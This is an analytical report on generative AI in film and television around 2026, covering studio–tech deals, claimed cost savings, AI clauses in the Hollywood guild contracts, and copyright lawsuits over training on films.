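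Lionsgate's experience suggests that a studio needs more than its old films to build its own film generator. Its library of 20,000 titles is far smaller than the collections used to train general video models. InterPositive also uses small datasets, but its software has a much easier task because it starts from a shot that somebody has already filmed.

Lionsgate still went on to take a stake in Runway. Runway (2026) announced the deal on 11 June and said the two would develop new projects together, beginning with a series of short episodes based on Lionsgate's existing stories. They did not say which stories or when the series would come out, according to TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*. IIPLA reports that Lionsgate did not disclose the size of the stake but said it hadn't paid cash. It may instead have offered Runway the use of its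 stories, or the publicity of working with a well-known studio, but that is a guess.

Runway's co-chief, Cristóbal Valenzuela, praised Lionsgate for treating AI as "a creative resource, not a cost-cutting tool". A series of AI-generated shorts is an odd example of this, since low cost is one of the main reasons to make them with AI.

### The older studios since August

In July, the five old studios were still officially uninvolved, but on 9 November Disney announced a partnership with Adobe, the company behind Photoshop, as Manfredi (2026) reports in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*. Disney will work with Firefly Foundry, Adobe's service for building custom models, to develop generative AI tailored to its own properties. The companies call the models "human-centered and artist-led".

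The idea resembles Lionsgate's first deal with Runway, and it could face the same shortage of training material. Disney has an advantage if it wants something narrower than a film generator, because a model that only has to draw Mickey Mouse correctly needs many good pictures of him, and no company has more of those than Disney.

Google has meanwhile tried to get other studios to grant the training rights that A24 withheld. It has reportedly held talks with several of the largest about paying to train its models on their films and series, according to gen-ai.news' *Google needs Hollywood more than the studios need AI* (2026), a summary published on 1 September. A studio that agreed would get money quickly, but might also help Google build a tool that lets outsiders make something close to a studio film. The decision would be hard to reverse, because a developer can't easily remove one company's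 films from a model after training.

In February, Disney, Paramount, the Motion Picture Association (which represents the studios) and others accused ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, of copyright infringement over its video model Seedance 2.0. But by August a studios' group had signed an AI deal with ByteDance, according to World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance*.

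The merger that Paramount and Warner Bros agreed in February may matter as much to them as any single AI contract. A combined company would have a bigger library to offer an AI developer, and the developer would have one fewer studio to turn to if talks failed.

### Amazon, which does all of it

Amazon owns MGM and Prime Video, as well as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to many of Amazon's Hollywood rivals. Samira Panah Bakhtiar of AWS described the business to The Economist as the "invisible backbone" of entertainment.

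In May 2026 Amazon MGM and AWS launched the GenAI Creators' Fund at AI on the Lot, an industry event in Los Angeles. Amazon ordered three animated series at the same time: *Cupcake & Friends* from BuzzFeed Studios, *Love, Diana Music Hunters* from the children's media company pocket.watch, and *Punky Duck*, which its director, Jorge R. Gutierrez, soon abandoned. The fund also offers grants for short films and trial projects by people with an online audience, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders* and Broadcast's *Amazon MGM & AWS created fund*. Amazon hasn't disclosed the size of the grants.

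For start-ups, the fund offers advice from Amazon's studio and cloud experts and a chance to test their software on a real production. This is valuable to a small company because studios are reluctant to use unproven tools on a film with a release date. Amazon gets an early look at companies it might later want to buy or host.

The fund's film-makers can also use Project Nara, an AI production platform that Amazon built on AWS and otherwise reserves for its own studio. The Decoder reports that Nara connects models from Amazon and other companies to programs that artists already use, such as the 3D program Blender and Adobe's editing tools. Amazon trained some of its models on Amazon MGM's own films and series, and the platform records where material came from, according to Blex Media's *Amazon MGM Studios Launches GenAI Creators’ Fund, Greenlights Three AI-Powered Animated Series*.

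Amazon combines all the approaches by building models, bringing in other developers' models, and working with start-ups that it doesn't own. An animator with an Amazon grant might use Amazon's platform and computers to make a series for its streaming service. The animator gets a budget and tools that few independents could afford, but loses both the platform and the buyer if Amazon cancels the series.

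### Is film AI a way to fill data centres?

As The Economist suggested, Amazon may promote film AI partly to earn a return on its data centres, and Google, which makes the popular Veo video models, may have similar reasons. The article doesn't quote anyone at either company citing this motive.

Some evidence supports the idea. Generating video takes a great deal of computing, and users throw many of the results away. The companies also need customers. Alphabet, Google's parent, expected to put between $175bn and $185bn into data centres and other long-term assets in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24*. At that rate, it spends the price of its A24 stake in under four hours. AWS also joined the film studio in setting up the Creators' Fund, which makes more sense if AWS hopes film-makers will become customers.

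Hollywood is too small to fill many data centres. If the whole American film business spent $1bn a year on AI computing, or 5% of a budget the size of Netflix's, the total would be about half a percent of Alphabet's planned investment for 2026, and Google, Amazon and their competitors would have to share it. Amazon also earns no outside revenue when its own studio uses Nara, because one part of the company is paying another.

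OpenAI's decision to close Sora also fits the theory poorly. In *Hollywood Gets AI-curious*, massiveflux cites the technology reporter Alex Heath, who explained that OpenAI's chips were too valuable to use on what an executive called "side quests" and that the company preferred to use them for coding. If film were a good way to earn money from AI chips, OpenAI would have had less reason to close Sora. Amazon and Google differ because they sell computing to other businesses and can charge a studio for every minute it uses. But while chips are scarce, a studio has to outbid programmers for them. Film would be more useful to a cloud company with too many data centres than to one short of chips.

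Hollywood may be worth more to these companies as an advertisement. Far more people make adverts, training videos and social media clips than make films, and a tool that a respected director uses will be easier to sell to them. Google has worked on its image in Hollywood before. In 2025 it backed three short films that used its tools, by the director Darren Aronofsky's studio, and it also helped make shorts, without using AI, that portrayed the technology more kindly than Hollywood usually does, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its talks about licensing films suggest that it also wants better training data. These motives fit the evidence at least as well as the one involving data centres, and a company can have several at once.

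### Who decides what gets made?

Critics worry that if studios come to depend on technology companies, those companies will gain influence over the films. Their main example is *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's film about the week in 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, and then took him back. In June 2026 Amazon MGM dropped the almost finished film after putting $40m into it. A few months earlier Amazon had invested $50bn in OpenAI, and people at preview screenings said the film was unsympathetic to Altman (Faber, 2026, *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?*).

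Amazon said only that a different studio would serve the film better. Guadagnino complained on Italian television about a "small oligarchy" with radical control. The timing is suspicious, and a studio doesn't give up $40m lightly, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI asked for the decision or that Amazon made it for OpenAI's sake. Another distributor, Neon, then picked up the film, so Amazon's refusal to release it did not suppress it.

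The case is also weaker evidence about AI tools than critics suggest. Amazon could drop *Artificial* because it owned the studio and had a financial interest in the film's subject, and it would have had the same power if Guadagnino had made the film without a computer. Faber notes that the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst tried to suppress *Citizen Kane* by banning his papers from mentioning it. Faber sees one difference today, which is that the companies with influence over studios now also have a stake in film-making tools.

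A tool supplier can raise its prices once a studio has trained its staff and arranged its work around one product. It also decides what its software will refuse to generate, so a war film or a satire about a real politician may run into rules written for the general public. Switching suppliers may still leave a studio dependent on large technology companies. Runway's backers include Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Particle.news' *Lionsgate Takes Stake in Runway to Co-Develop AI-Generated Content* (2026).

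The studios reply that the technology is coming anyway and that they prefer to help shape it. When fans attacked the Google deal, Sophia Shin, who runs communications at A24, told Wired that the company would "rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines". The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies* counters that fear of missing out is a bad reason to do business with technology companies, citing Disney's rush to partner with OpenAI shortly before Sora closed.

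A24's argument is the stronger one, at least for its own deal. It took Google's money, kept its library from Google and remained free to work with others, so it would lose fairly little if the research failed. Few film-makers could get such terms. A small production company that rents Veo by the month has to accept Google's standard contract, and its only real bargaining power is the ability to cancel.

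## How much time and money does AI save?

Film companies have published few figures for what AI saves them, and nearly all come from executives and producers with a stake in the technology. No company has published a budget for the same work without AI. The figures also cover very different amounts of work, from a single shot to a whole film.

### Netflix's two figures

In July 2025 Ted Sarandos told investors that a team using AI had finished the collapsing building in *The Eternaut* ten times faster than it could have with traditional effects tools, according to TVBEurope. He didn't say how long either method takes, so the work could have taken two days instead of 20, or one week instead of ten. He gave no cost figures either, saying only that traditional effects would have been too expensive for the show's budget.

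A year later he said that the 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* were made "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options", according to Netflix's *FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). He did not name those options, but POV Magazine, which covers documentaries, took him to mean dramatic re-enactment or animation. The amount saved is unclear, because filming hundreds of people in costume could cost a very different sum from animating them.

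The saving also isn't due only to generative AI. Netflix says that for the series, its effects company, Eyeline, combined generated material with ordinary effects work and volumetric capture, which records a performer from many sides to make a three-dimensional version.

The second figure is probably the better guide to longer work, because it covers 17 minutes of footage, while the first covers one short sequence chosen as a success story. For the roughly 300 titles that used generative AI in 2026, Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) claims faster work at a lower cost but doesn't quantify either.

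### Productions built around AI

The biggest claims come from people who have planned whole productions around AI. Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* gives figures for *House of David*, a Prime Video drama about the biblical king, and for its director Jon Erwin's methods. TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie* gives figures for Liman's film about the inventor of Bitcoin. Masunaga's (2026) interview, *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*, covers Amazon's hopes for its own shows.

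| Production | Cost with AI | Cost without AI | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *House of David*, season 2 | under $5m an episode | $12m–15m an episode | Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes (Miami Herald) |
| Erwin's method in general | under 30% of the usual cost | not given | Erwin (Miami Herald) |
| *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* | $70m | over $300m | The film's producers (TheWrap) |
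| Amazon shows (a forecast) | a half to a fifth of the usual cost | not given | Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM (Masunaga) |

The higher figure for *House of David* is what studios thought such a show would need, and Erwin declined to disclose the budget. The second season also moved some filming from Greece to a Los Angeles stage with an LED wall, which would have changed the cost even without generative AI. According to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI*, Erwin called the cost of the AI shots "minuscule" compared with traditional effects, but he gave no figure.

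The Bitcoin film's savings estimate rests on the weakest comparison. Its producers own the AI company that made it, and their $300m figure for making it without AI assumes a shoot in about 200 locations, including Antarctica. One of them, Ryan Kavanaugh, called that version "unproducible". No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* doubts that a thriller about a journalist could cost as much as a superhero film, and says the claim is probably impossible to verify without the script or a line producer's breakdown. A producer without AI would have cut most of the locations, so it would be fairer to compare the film with what Liman could have made for $70m without AI.

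The cast finished in 20 days, but the producers then planned 30 weeks of post-production with 55 AI artists. That is 1,650 weeks of work, or about 32 years for one person. According to PPC Land, Liman said in May that he had first estimated that post-production would take 40 years, and that the film was now six months from delivery. The comparison means little unless we know how many people would have shared those 40 years of work.

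Erwin's *The Old Stories: Moses* is more convincing evidence of speed. He had the idea over Christmas, wrote the script in January and filmed in March, and the first of its three episodes reached Prime Video in May. Preparation took three weeks and filming took one, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*. Five months from idea to screen is very quick for a biblical epic, and outsiders can check the release date, though not his costs.

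AI doesn't always save money. Connie He, a former Pixar artist who joined Google, told TheWrap that AI probably made her short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* more expensive than traditional animation. Her team animated every frame and then restyled it with a custom model, so the software added a step. Her remark is easy to believe because it doesn't help Google sell its products.

### The ten-second clip

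Eline van der Velden's Tilly Norwood clip for The Economist seems to show a much larger saving. The software took four minutes, and van der Velden estimated that filming the scene on location would have taken half a day. If half a day means five hours, the software was 75 times faster.

But four minutes is only the computer's time for one attempt. Van der Velden didn't say how many more a professional clip would need, so the following numbers are invented to show the effect:

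| Work included | Total time | Compared with five hours of filming |
|---|---|---|
| One take | 4 minutes | 75 times faster |
| 15 takes | 60 minutes | 5 times faster |
| Plus 4 minutes after each take to judge it and reword the prompt | 120 minutes | 2.5 times faster |
| Plus an hour to fix errors and match the colour | 180 minutes | 1.7 times faster |

The comparison is rough. AI may save more time than it suggests, because a user can run several takes at once and filmed footage needs finishing work too. But a crew that spends half a day on location usually comes back with several angles and line readings for the editor to choose from.

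An AI clip that is barely quicker to make may still be far cheaper, because it takes fewer people. If 20 people work for five hours on location, that is 100 hours of work, compared with three for the person at the computer.

The number of takes a shot needs depends on what is in it. For the parting of the Red Sea in *Moses*, many different waves would have been acceptable. Erwin's team tried 18 versions and threw away the ones that didn't work. Erwin generated the water in less than an hour, rather than the weeks the traditional process takes.

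Historical figures are harder to generate, since they have to look the same from one shot to the next. In January 2026, the director Darren Aronofsky's AI studio and Time magazine released the first episodes of *On This Day... 1776*, a series of short AI-generated videos about the American Revolution. The team generated the shots one at a time, and people then joined them together and cleaned them up. This involved weeks of prompting and re-prompting, according to Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026).

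### From a cheaper shot to a cheaper film

Even a large saving on one shot can reduce a film's total cost only slightly, because most of the budget goes to other things. If AI cuts the cost of a share *s* of the budget by a fraction *r*, the whole budget falls by a fraction *s* × *r*.

For illustration, suppose that effects make up 15% of a film's budget and AI halves their cost. The film becomes 15% × 50% = 7.5% cheaper, so a $100m film costs $92.5m. The 15% is an assumption, since the share is much larger in a space-battle film than in a courtroom drama. The 50% matches Sarandos's claim. No Film School's *James Cameron Wants to Cut Blockbuster Budgets in Half* describes Cameron's similar ambition to "cut the cost of [VFX] in half". Even if AI made the effects free, this film would still cost $85m.

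AI can speed up tasks such as removing stunt wires, but it does little to reduce several other costs, including stars' fees. Jennifer Turner, a former Sony television executive interviewed in *TV and movies are so expensive to produce* (Lake, 2025), blamed rising budgets on the price of rights and stars and on the growing scale of productions. Rob Rosenberg, formerly of Showtime, said that streaming companies competing for a project sometimes paid ten times what they could have.

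McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* reports higher expectations, with studio executives forecasting efficiency gains of up to 80–90% in effects and 3D modelling. It also estimates that the stages before and after filming account for about half of production spending. That half includes tasks such as editing and sound, to which the 80–90% does not apply, so the two figures can't be multiplied to predict that films will become 40–45% cheaper. The 80–90% is also a forecast by unnamed executives, published by a firm that sells advice on adopting new technology.

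The formula also helps to explain why Erwin and Liman's producers claim much larger savings. A fall from $300m to $70m is a saving of 77%. AI can't cut any cost by more than 100%, so the new method must have affected at least 77% of the original budget. Cheaper effects alone could hardly save that much. The production also had to avoid travel, large sets and long shoots by filming everything on one stage. A studio that adds AI to an otherwise ordinary film shouldn't expect similar savings.

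Similarly, an effects team that finishes a shot in two days instead of 20 gets the film out earlier only if everyone else was waiting for that shot. The time saved can still matter when a deadline is fixed, as it was for *Moses*, because Ben Kingsley had only a short gap before his next job.

### Where the savings go

Some savings are measured against money the production would never have spent. Suppose a battle scene would cost $1m by traditional methods and $500,000 with AI, and the production can't afford $1m. Without AI, the director would drop the scene. Using AI to include it therefore adds $500,000 to the budget, although the company can truthfully say it made the scene at half the traditional cost.

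Sarandos said that the AI footage in *The American Experiment* cost half as much as the alternatives and that it expanded the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before". If the second claim is right, much of the saving is measured against money Netflix would not have spent. Erwin said more directly that the right comparison for *Moses* is with a series that "would have never been made otherwise". That is a reasonable defence of the project, but it makes his 30% figure rather hypothetical.

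A studio executive told McKinsey that when effects get cheaper, "the movie doesn't get cheaper—it looks better". Cheng wants Amazon to make more shows for the same money. When an analyst asked on Netflix's July call whether savings might go towards more content and better pay for talent, Sarandos said they would "likely be reinvested into more content" and did not mention pay.

Netflix's spending fits that answer so far. It spent $16.2bn on content in 2024 and $17.1bn in 2025, and could spend up to $20bn in 2026, according to *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026). Spending the full $20bn would be a rise of about 17% in a year. Netflix forecast a rise of about 10% because it was counting the expense in its accounts, which spreads the cost of a title over time. The average rise over the previous five years was 8%. In October the budget was still around $20bn,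 according to Stout's *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*.

AI could be saving Netflix money even though its spending is rising, since the company may be getting more for its money and is also buying more live events. Shareholders may well get part of any savings, rather than all of it going into films. In July Netflix expected its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, to rise from 29.5% in 2025 to 31.5%, though higher prices and more advertising could explain that without AI.

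### Would cheaper films mean fewer sequels?

Erwin told The Economist that he hopes AI will upend Hollywood's "unsustainable economics", in which huge costs make studios cautious and lead to endless sequels. Cheng also thinks lower costs would let Amazon take more creative risks.

In principle, cutting costs lets a studio make more films and so improves its chance of having a hit. For example, a studio with $200m could make two original films at $100m each. If each has a one-in-four chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit is about 44%. If AI halves the cost of each film, the studio can make four, and the chance rises to about 68%.

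However, this depends on savings much larger than 7.5%. Each extra film also needs its own advertising campaign, which may cost as much as before. AI makes sequels cheaper too, so a studio that prefers them because audiences already know the characters will still have that reason when sequels and original films both cost half as much.

Recent box-office results support part of Erwin's argument. On one weekend in 2026, *Backrooms*, which cost $10m, took $81.4m in America and Canada, Masunaga reports. *Obsession*, made for less than $1m, also beat a *Star Wars* film that was in its second week. Cheap films can compete with franchises. But Kane Parsons, who directed *Backrooms*, is hostile to generative AI, so his success is a poor argument for using it. His film was also less risky for A24 because he based it on his own popular online series. One weekend's results are not enough to tell whether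 studios are changing what they make.

Erwin's own choices don't help his case much. AI has helped him make an ambitious series that studios might have refused, but he is using it to build a franchise. *Moses* is a prequel to *House of David*, and he is already planning more instalments about figures who lived before David, according to 98.3 FM The Word's *3 Reasons Families Will Love 'The Old Stories'*.

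He has also seen equipment get cheaper before. When he started out in the 1990s, he used a $3,000 digital camera instead of a $300,000 35mm film camera. Cheap cameras helped newcomers like him get into the business, and most film-makers now shoot digitally, but the big studios kept making sequels.

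## What do the union contracts allow and forbid?

No guild contract bans generative AI outright. The contracts mostly set out whom a studio must ask, tell or pay when AI affects the work of a writer, actor or director. The guilds won the first of these rules in 2023 and added to them in 2026.

### The 2023 settlements

Under the writers' contract, AI isn't a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and outlines that earn writers pay and credit. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, explains that a studio may give a writer an AI-generated screenplay to fix, but it must treat that person as the first writer and can't pay the fee for a rewrite. The AI draft also doesn't count as source material, the way a novel would, so it can't reduce the writer's credit.

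The company must also tell writers if anything it gives them contains AI-generated material. It can't make them use a program such as ChatGPT, though they may choose to use one if the company agrees. The writers wanted a ban on using their scripts to train AI but didn't get one. The guild only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

Actors approved their contract in December 2023 with 78.33% of the vote, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The contract requires consent for two kinds of digital replica. An employment-based replica copies someone the producer has hired for the film. An independently created replica is made from other sources, such as old footage or a model the actor already owns.

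For an employment-based replica, the producer must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. In a television series, SAG-AFTRA tells members, that means identifying each episode. The producer needs new consent if the plan changes. An actor can also refuse to let a producer put the actor's name and features into a prompt to generate a character with, for example, recognisably the same eyes.

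The contract made two large exceptions. Producers could alter a performance without further consent if they stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded", and they could use a replica to dub an actor into another language. For synthetic performers, producers only had to notify the union and bargain with it.

The directors had settled first, without a strike. The Directors Guild of America announced that 87% of voters approved the contract, on a turnout of 41% (DGA, 2023). The contract prevents studios from handing a guild member's duties to generative AI.

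### What changed in 2026

The three new contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The AMPTP wanted the longer term and offered record contributions to the guilds' health plans to get it, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Health was the writers' main concern. Their deal should add at least $321m to their health fund over four years, while their new AI clause is one paragraph long.

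Under the contract text published by the WGA (2026), a company must notify the guild if it sells an outside AI developer a licence to train on writers' scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* reports that the contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 and that 90.4% of the 4,738 writers who voted approved it.

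The actors' contract is much more detailed. SAG-AFTRA began talks in February, paused while the studios negotiated with the writers, and reached a deal on 2 May. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members backed it with 91.4% of the vote, according to Screen Daily, although fewer than one in five eligible members voted.

Several new clauses close loopholes that had opened since 2023, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows. The 2023 dispute over extras was about scanning them, but software can now build a replica from a film's ordinary footage. The contract gives actors and extras the same protection whether or not anyone scans them. A producer that wants a scan must have a business reason it could explain, but it doesn't have to volunteer it.

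Other changes affect pay and control:

- An independently created replica now earns at least the union's daily rate, and residuals where a human performance would. Before, the pay was open to negotiation.
- Producers need consent to dub an actor with a replica, but only for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027.
- During a strike, producers can't use a replica to do work that the actor could refuse to do in person.
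- A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same duties.

The directors reached their agreement on 9 June and approved it later that month by a margin the DGA (2026) called overwhelming, though it gave no figures. The guild's guide for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), sums up the main AI change as "footage is footage", meaning that the director has the same authority over a shot whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Studios must tell directors, while negotiating to hire them, whether and how a project will use AI. They will also pay to train guild members to use it, which suggests that the directors expect it to spread widely.

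None of the guilds won a share of the money studios may earn by licensing films to AI companies. They secured only notice and a meeting. TheWrap reports that the AMPTP refused to discuss sharing revenue from public-facing AI models because the studios didn't yet know how to make money from them. That was a reasonable description of the market in the spring, after Disney's deal with OpenAI collapsed. But by September Google was reportedly offering several large studios money for training rights, and the guilds can't reopen their contracts until 2030.

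### The "Tilly tax"

SAG-AFTRA also failed to get the "Tilly tax", a payment nicknamed after Tilly Norwood. Producers who used a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund what a human would have earned in the role. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, wanted "the economic incentives [to] drive work for humans", according to *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026).

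Suppose a human would earn $10,000 for a small part and a synthetic performer would cost $1,000 to generate. The tax would raise the cost of the synthetic performer to $11,000, so a producer would need a reason other than saving on wages to choose it.

The studios rejected the idea. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, two studio sources said the AMPTP didn't want to write rules for something its members weren't yet doing. According to The Next Web, studios also argued that an invented character is different from a copy of a real person. That is true, but the union's case was about lost work, and an actor replaced by a synthetic performer loses the part whether or not it copies a real person.

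The producers agreed that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that it adds this value over both a human and a digital replica. Crabtree-Ireland gave TheWrap the example of a stunt too dangerous for anyone to perform. The union would ask why the producer couldn't use a digital replica of a stunt performer, who would have to consent and be paid.

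The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and ask for more than a human would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month.

For small parts, this may be a stronger deterrent than the tax, since it would make no sense for a producer to delay a film by a month to avoid paying an actor for one day. It is a weaker deterrent for a leading role, where a synthetic performer might save millions and the producer can plan around the delay. A promise about what producers "intend" is also looser than one about what they will do, and lawyers could argue over what counts as breaking it.

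The contract's definition of a "Synthetic" also excludes any character voiced by a human, so a producer might generate a face and body and hire someone only to speak the lines. The promise covers only human roles. Norwood's part in *Misaligned* is an AI being, so the promise might not apply even if the film is made under the contract.

TheWrap reports that the union does have a "Tilly tax" for commercials and expects it to discourage widespread use of synthetic performers there. That makes it look more like the studios refused because of money than because such a charge is hard to write into a contract.

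### Crew and animation workers

The crew unions negotiated in 2024, so their AI terms are older. IATSE's contract lets companies require crew members to work with AI, but not to write prompts in a way that displaces another worker under the contract. An art director could refuse to generate sets if doing so would put a colleague out of a job. The clause does less to stop a studio from giving the same task to someone outside the union.

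The Teamsters, who drive the trucks and vans, also have an agreement with the AMPTP, the Local 399 *Memorandum of Agreement of August 1, 2024* (2024). Generated images threaten their jobs indirectly, because a film that uses them to replace three locations with one stage needs fewer drivers.

The Next Web reports that the Animation Guild, a branch of IATSE, has won the right to make studios bargain over AI's effects. A studio that bargains in good faith can still use AI, so the guild has no veto. Animators have more at stake than most film workers because an AI generator's output can replace all of their work.

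The main IATSE and Teamsters contracts and the Animation Guild's master agreement all expire on 31 July 2027, according to the guild's *Contracts & Wages*. Some animators have separate deals, including one at DreamWorks that lasts until July 2028 and one at Sony Pictures Animation that lasts until September 2028 (Animation Guild, 2026). The next big negotiation over AI will therefore involve crews and animators, while writers, actors and directors are under contract until 2030.

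### Five uses of AI on one film

Suppose an AMPTP studio starts filming in Los Angeles in March 2027 on a fictional drama about a footballer, with a guild writer, director and cast.

| Use of AI | Permitted? | Whose consent? | Who must know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot drafts the script and a writer revises it | Yes, at a first writer's pay | Nobody's | The writer |
| Software copies 40 hired extras to fill a stadium | Yes | Each extra's | The extras |
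| Software fills the stadium with invented people | Probably, but the studio may have to bargain | No individual's | SAG-AFTRA, if they count as synthetics |
| Software makes the lead, who is 45, look 80 | Yes | The actor's, unless the script he had already showed him at 80 | The actor, if he must consent |
| Software generates a harbour behind the actors | Yes | Nobody's | The director, whom the studio must consult |

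The script is the simplest case, but the rule covers only material the studio gives the writer. If an executive reads an AI-generated plot and then presents it in a meeting as their own, the writer may never find out. The studio doesn't have to tell the guild about the plot either.

The crowd is a harder case. If the studio wants to use the same 40 extras' replicas in a sequel, it has to ask them again. If it invents the spectators, the dispute would be over whether they count as synthetics, which must occupy a role and give "the clear impression" of being a real performer. A woman in the front row who leaps up and hugs a stranger might qualify, but a blurred figure in row 60 probably wouldn't.

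Dates matter for the ageing scene. Suppose the actor performs it on 10 March from a script in which he is 45, and in April the studio rewrites it to show the character in old age. In 2023 a producer might have argued that the new version was "scripted". The 2026 contract counts only a script that the actor received by the last day he performed the scene, so the studio now needs his consent. It would also need his consent to have the replica perform a new scene. But it could use the replica to dub him into Spanish without asking, because filming began four months too early for the new dubbing rule to apply.

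The studio has to consult the director about using AI to generate the harbour, but the director can't necessarily stop it. If the studio goes ahead, the director has the same say over the generated harbour as over a real one. If the studio already planned to generate the harbour when it was hiring the director, it should have said so then. The painters and carpenters who might have built a quayside get no say.

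### What the contracts miss

The contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and most visual-effects artists don't have a union contract. If the studio hires an outside effects firm to work on the harbour, the studio still has to consult the director, but the firm's artists may have no protection if AI does most of their work. Actors should keep more of their protection when work is outsourced, because the producer is still responsible for getting their consent.

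Work abroad is a bigger gap. Two of the three AI productions that Netflix named in July came from India and Brazil. The Directors Guild tried to extend its coverage of members who work overseas, but the studios agreed only to keep talking and to remind producers not to discriminate against guild members, according to the news report *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. Another gap is micro-dramas, where AI is already replacing actors in China. If a major studio starts making them on more than an experimental scale, SAG-AFTRA can ask to discuss terms and, if the talks fail, publish advice.

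The training clauses are narrower than they first appear. A studio has to notify the writers or actors only if it licenses their work to a company outside its own group, gets paid for it, and the work will train a commercial system open to the public. Applied to deals already made or discussed, those conditions exclude a good deal:

- Netflix owns InterPositive, so training its models on Netflix footage wouldn't count as licensing to an outsider.
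- Amazon trained models on Amazon MGM's films, which also keeps the work inside the group.
- Disney's planned models with Adobe are for its own properties. If only Disney can use them, they aren't open to the public.
- A sale of training rights to Google for its Veo video models would require notice.

The clauses also don't bind developers that take films without a licence, because those developers haven't signed the contracts. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios and streamers asking them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work. Advertising is again ahead of film. SAG-AFTRA describes its 2025 commercials contract as the first to restrict the use of performers' work to train AI.

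Even a well-drafted clause depends on someone noticing a breach. An actor will usually notice a line they never spoke, but may not notice a slight change to their facial expression. A writer can't easily tell whether a page of notes came from an executive or a chatbot. The WGA asks members to report any AI they come across at work, which helps only if they recognise it.

### Has anyone tested the clauses?

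No well-known arbitration ruling covers the AI terms of the film contracts. The WGA's list of its own actions on AI, updated on 13 November 2026, contains letters, court briefs and support for bills, but no grievance against a studio. No major studio has publicly tried to put a synthetic performer in a human role, so nobody has had to prove "significant additional value".

The closest public dispute involved a video game. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair-labour-practice charge against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic Games, for using an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite*. James Earl Jones's family had agreed to the use of the voice, but the union complained that the company had replaced work covered by a union contract without giving notice or bargaining. The dispute fell under a different contract, so it doesn't settle what the film clauses mean, but it shows that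 the union will object even when the owner of a voice has given permission.

The absence of film cases could mean that studios are obeying the rules, that breaches go unnoticed, or that the parties settle in private, as they often do in labour disputes. SAG-AFTRA expects its synthetics clause to confine the technology to a handful of unusual cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty deters studios, because they can't know what an arbitrator will decide. That deterrent works only until the first ruling. If an arbitrator accepts a lower cost or a faster schedule as "significant additional value", other producers will be able to cite that precedent, and the actors will have to wait until 2030 to negotiate a better definition.

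## What limits does copyright law set?

AI developers that never signed a union contract still have to obey copyright law. The law raises three questions about AI in film-making: whether a developer may train a model on films without permission, whether the model's output infringes someone's copyright, and whether a studio can own what it makes with AI. Answering one doesn't settle the others. A developer could train a model lawfully and still be liable when it produces an image of Darth Vader. A studio could use the same model to invent a character without breaking any law, yet be unable to stop a rival from copying it.

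### Training on films without permission

Training a model on a film involves copying it, so AI companies usually argue that the copying is "fair use", an exception in American law. Grant (2026) explains in *Midjourney strikes back* that judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. AI companies stress the purpose, calling training "transformative" because a model learns patterns from films and doesn't show the films to an audience. Copyright owners stress the damage to their market.

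Hollywood's main test case is against Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to software that generates images and short videos. Disney and Universal sued on 11 June 2025, Warner Bros followed in September, and the court has combined the cases. In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the studios argue that Midjourney must have copied their work, because otherwise its service could not be a "virtual vending machine" for their characters. Midjourney replies that every advanced image generator needs billions of publicly available images, and that training on them is "a textbook fair use".

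By mid-October 2026 no judge had decided that question in the studios' lawsuits. The best guides are two June 2025 rulings in California about books. In one, the judge found that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then settled with authors for $1.5bn, which Jenifer Wallis, a lawyer, puts at about $3,000 a work, compared with a legal maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. The other judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors who sued had little evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. Some outlets reported that he had declared such training fair use even when the books were pirated, but Wallis says the order doesn't say that.

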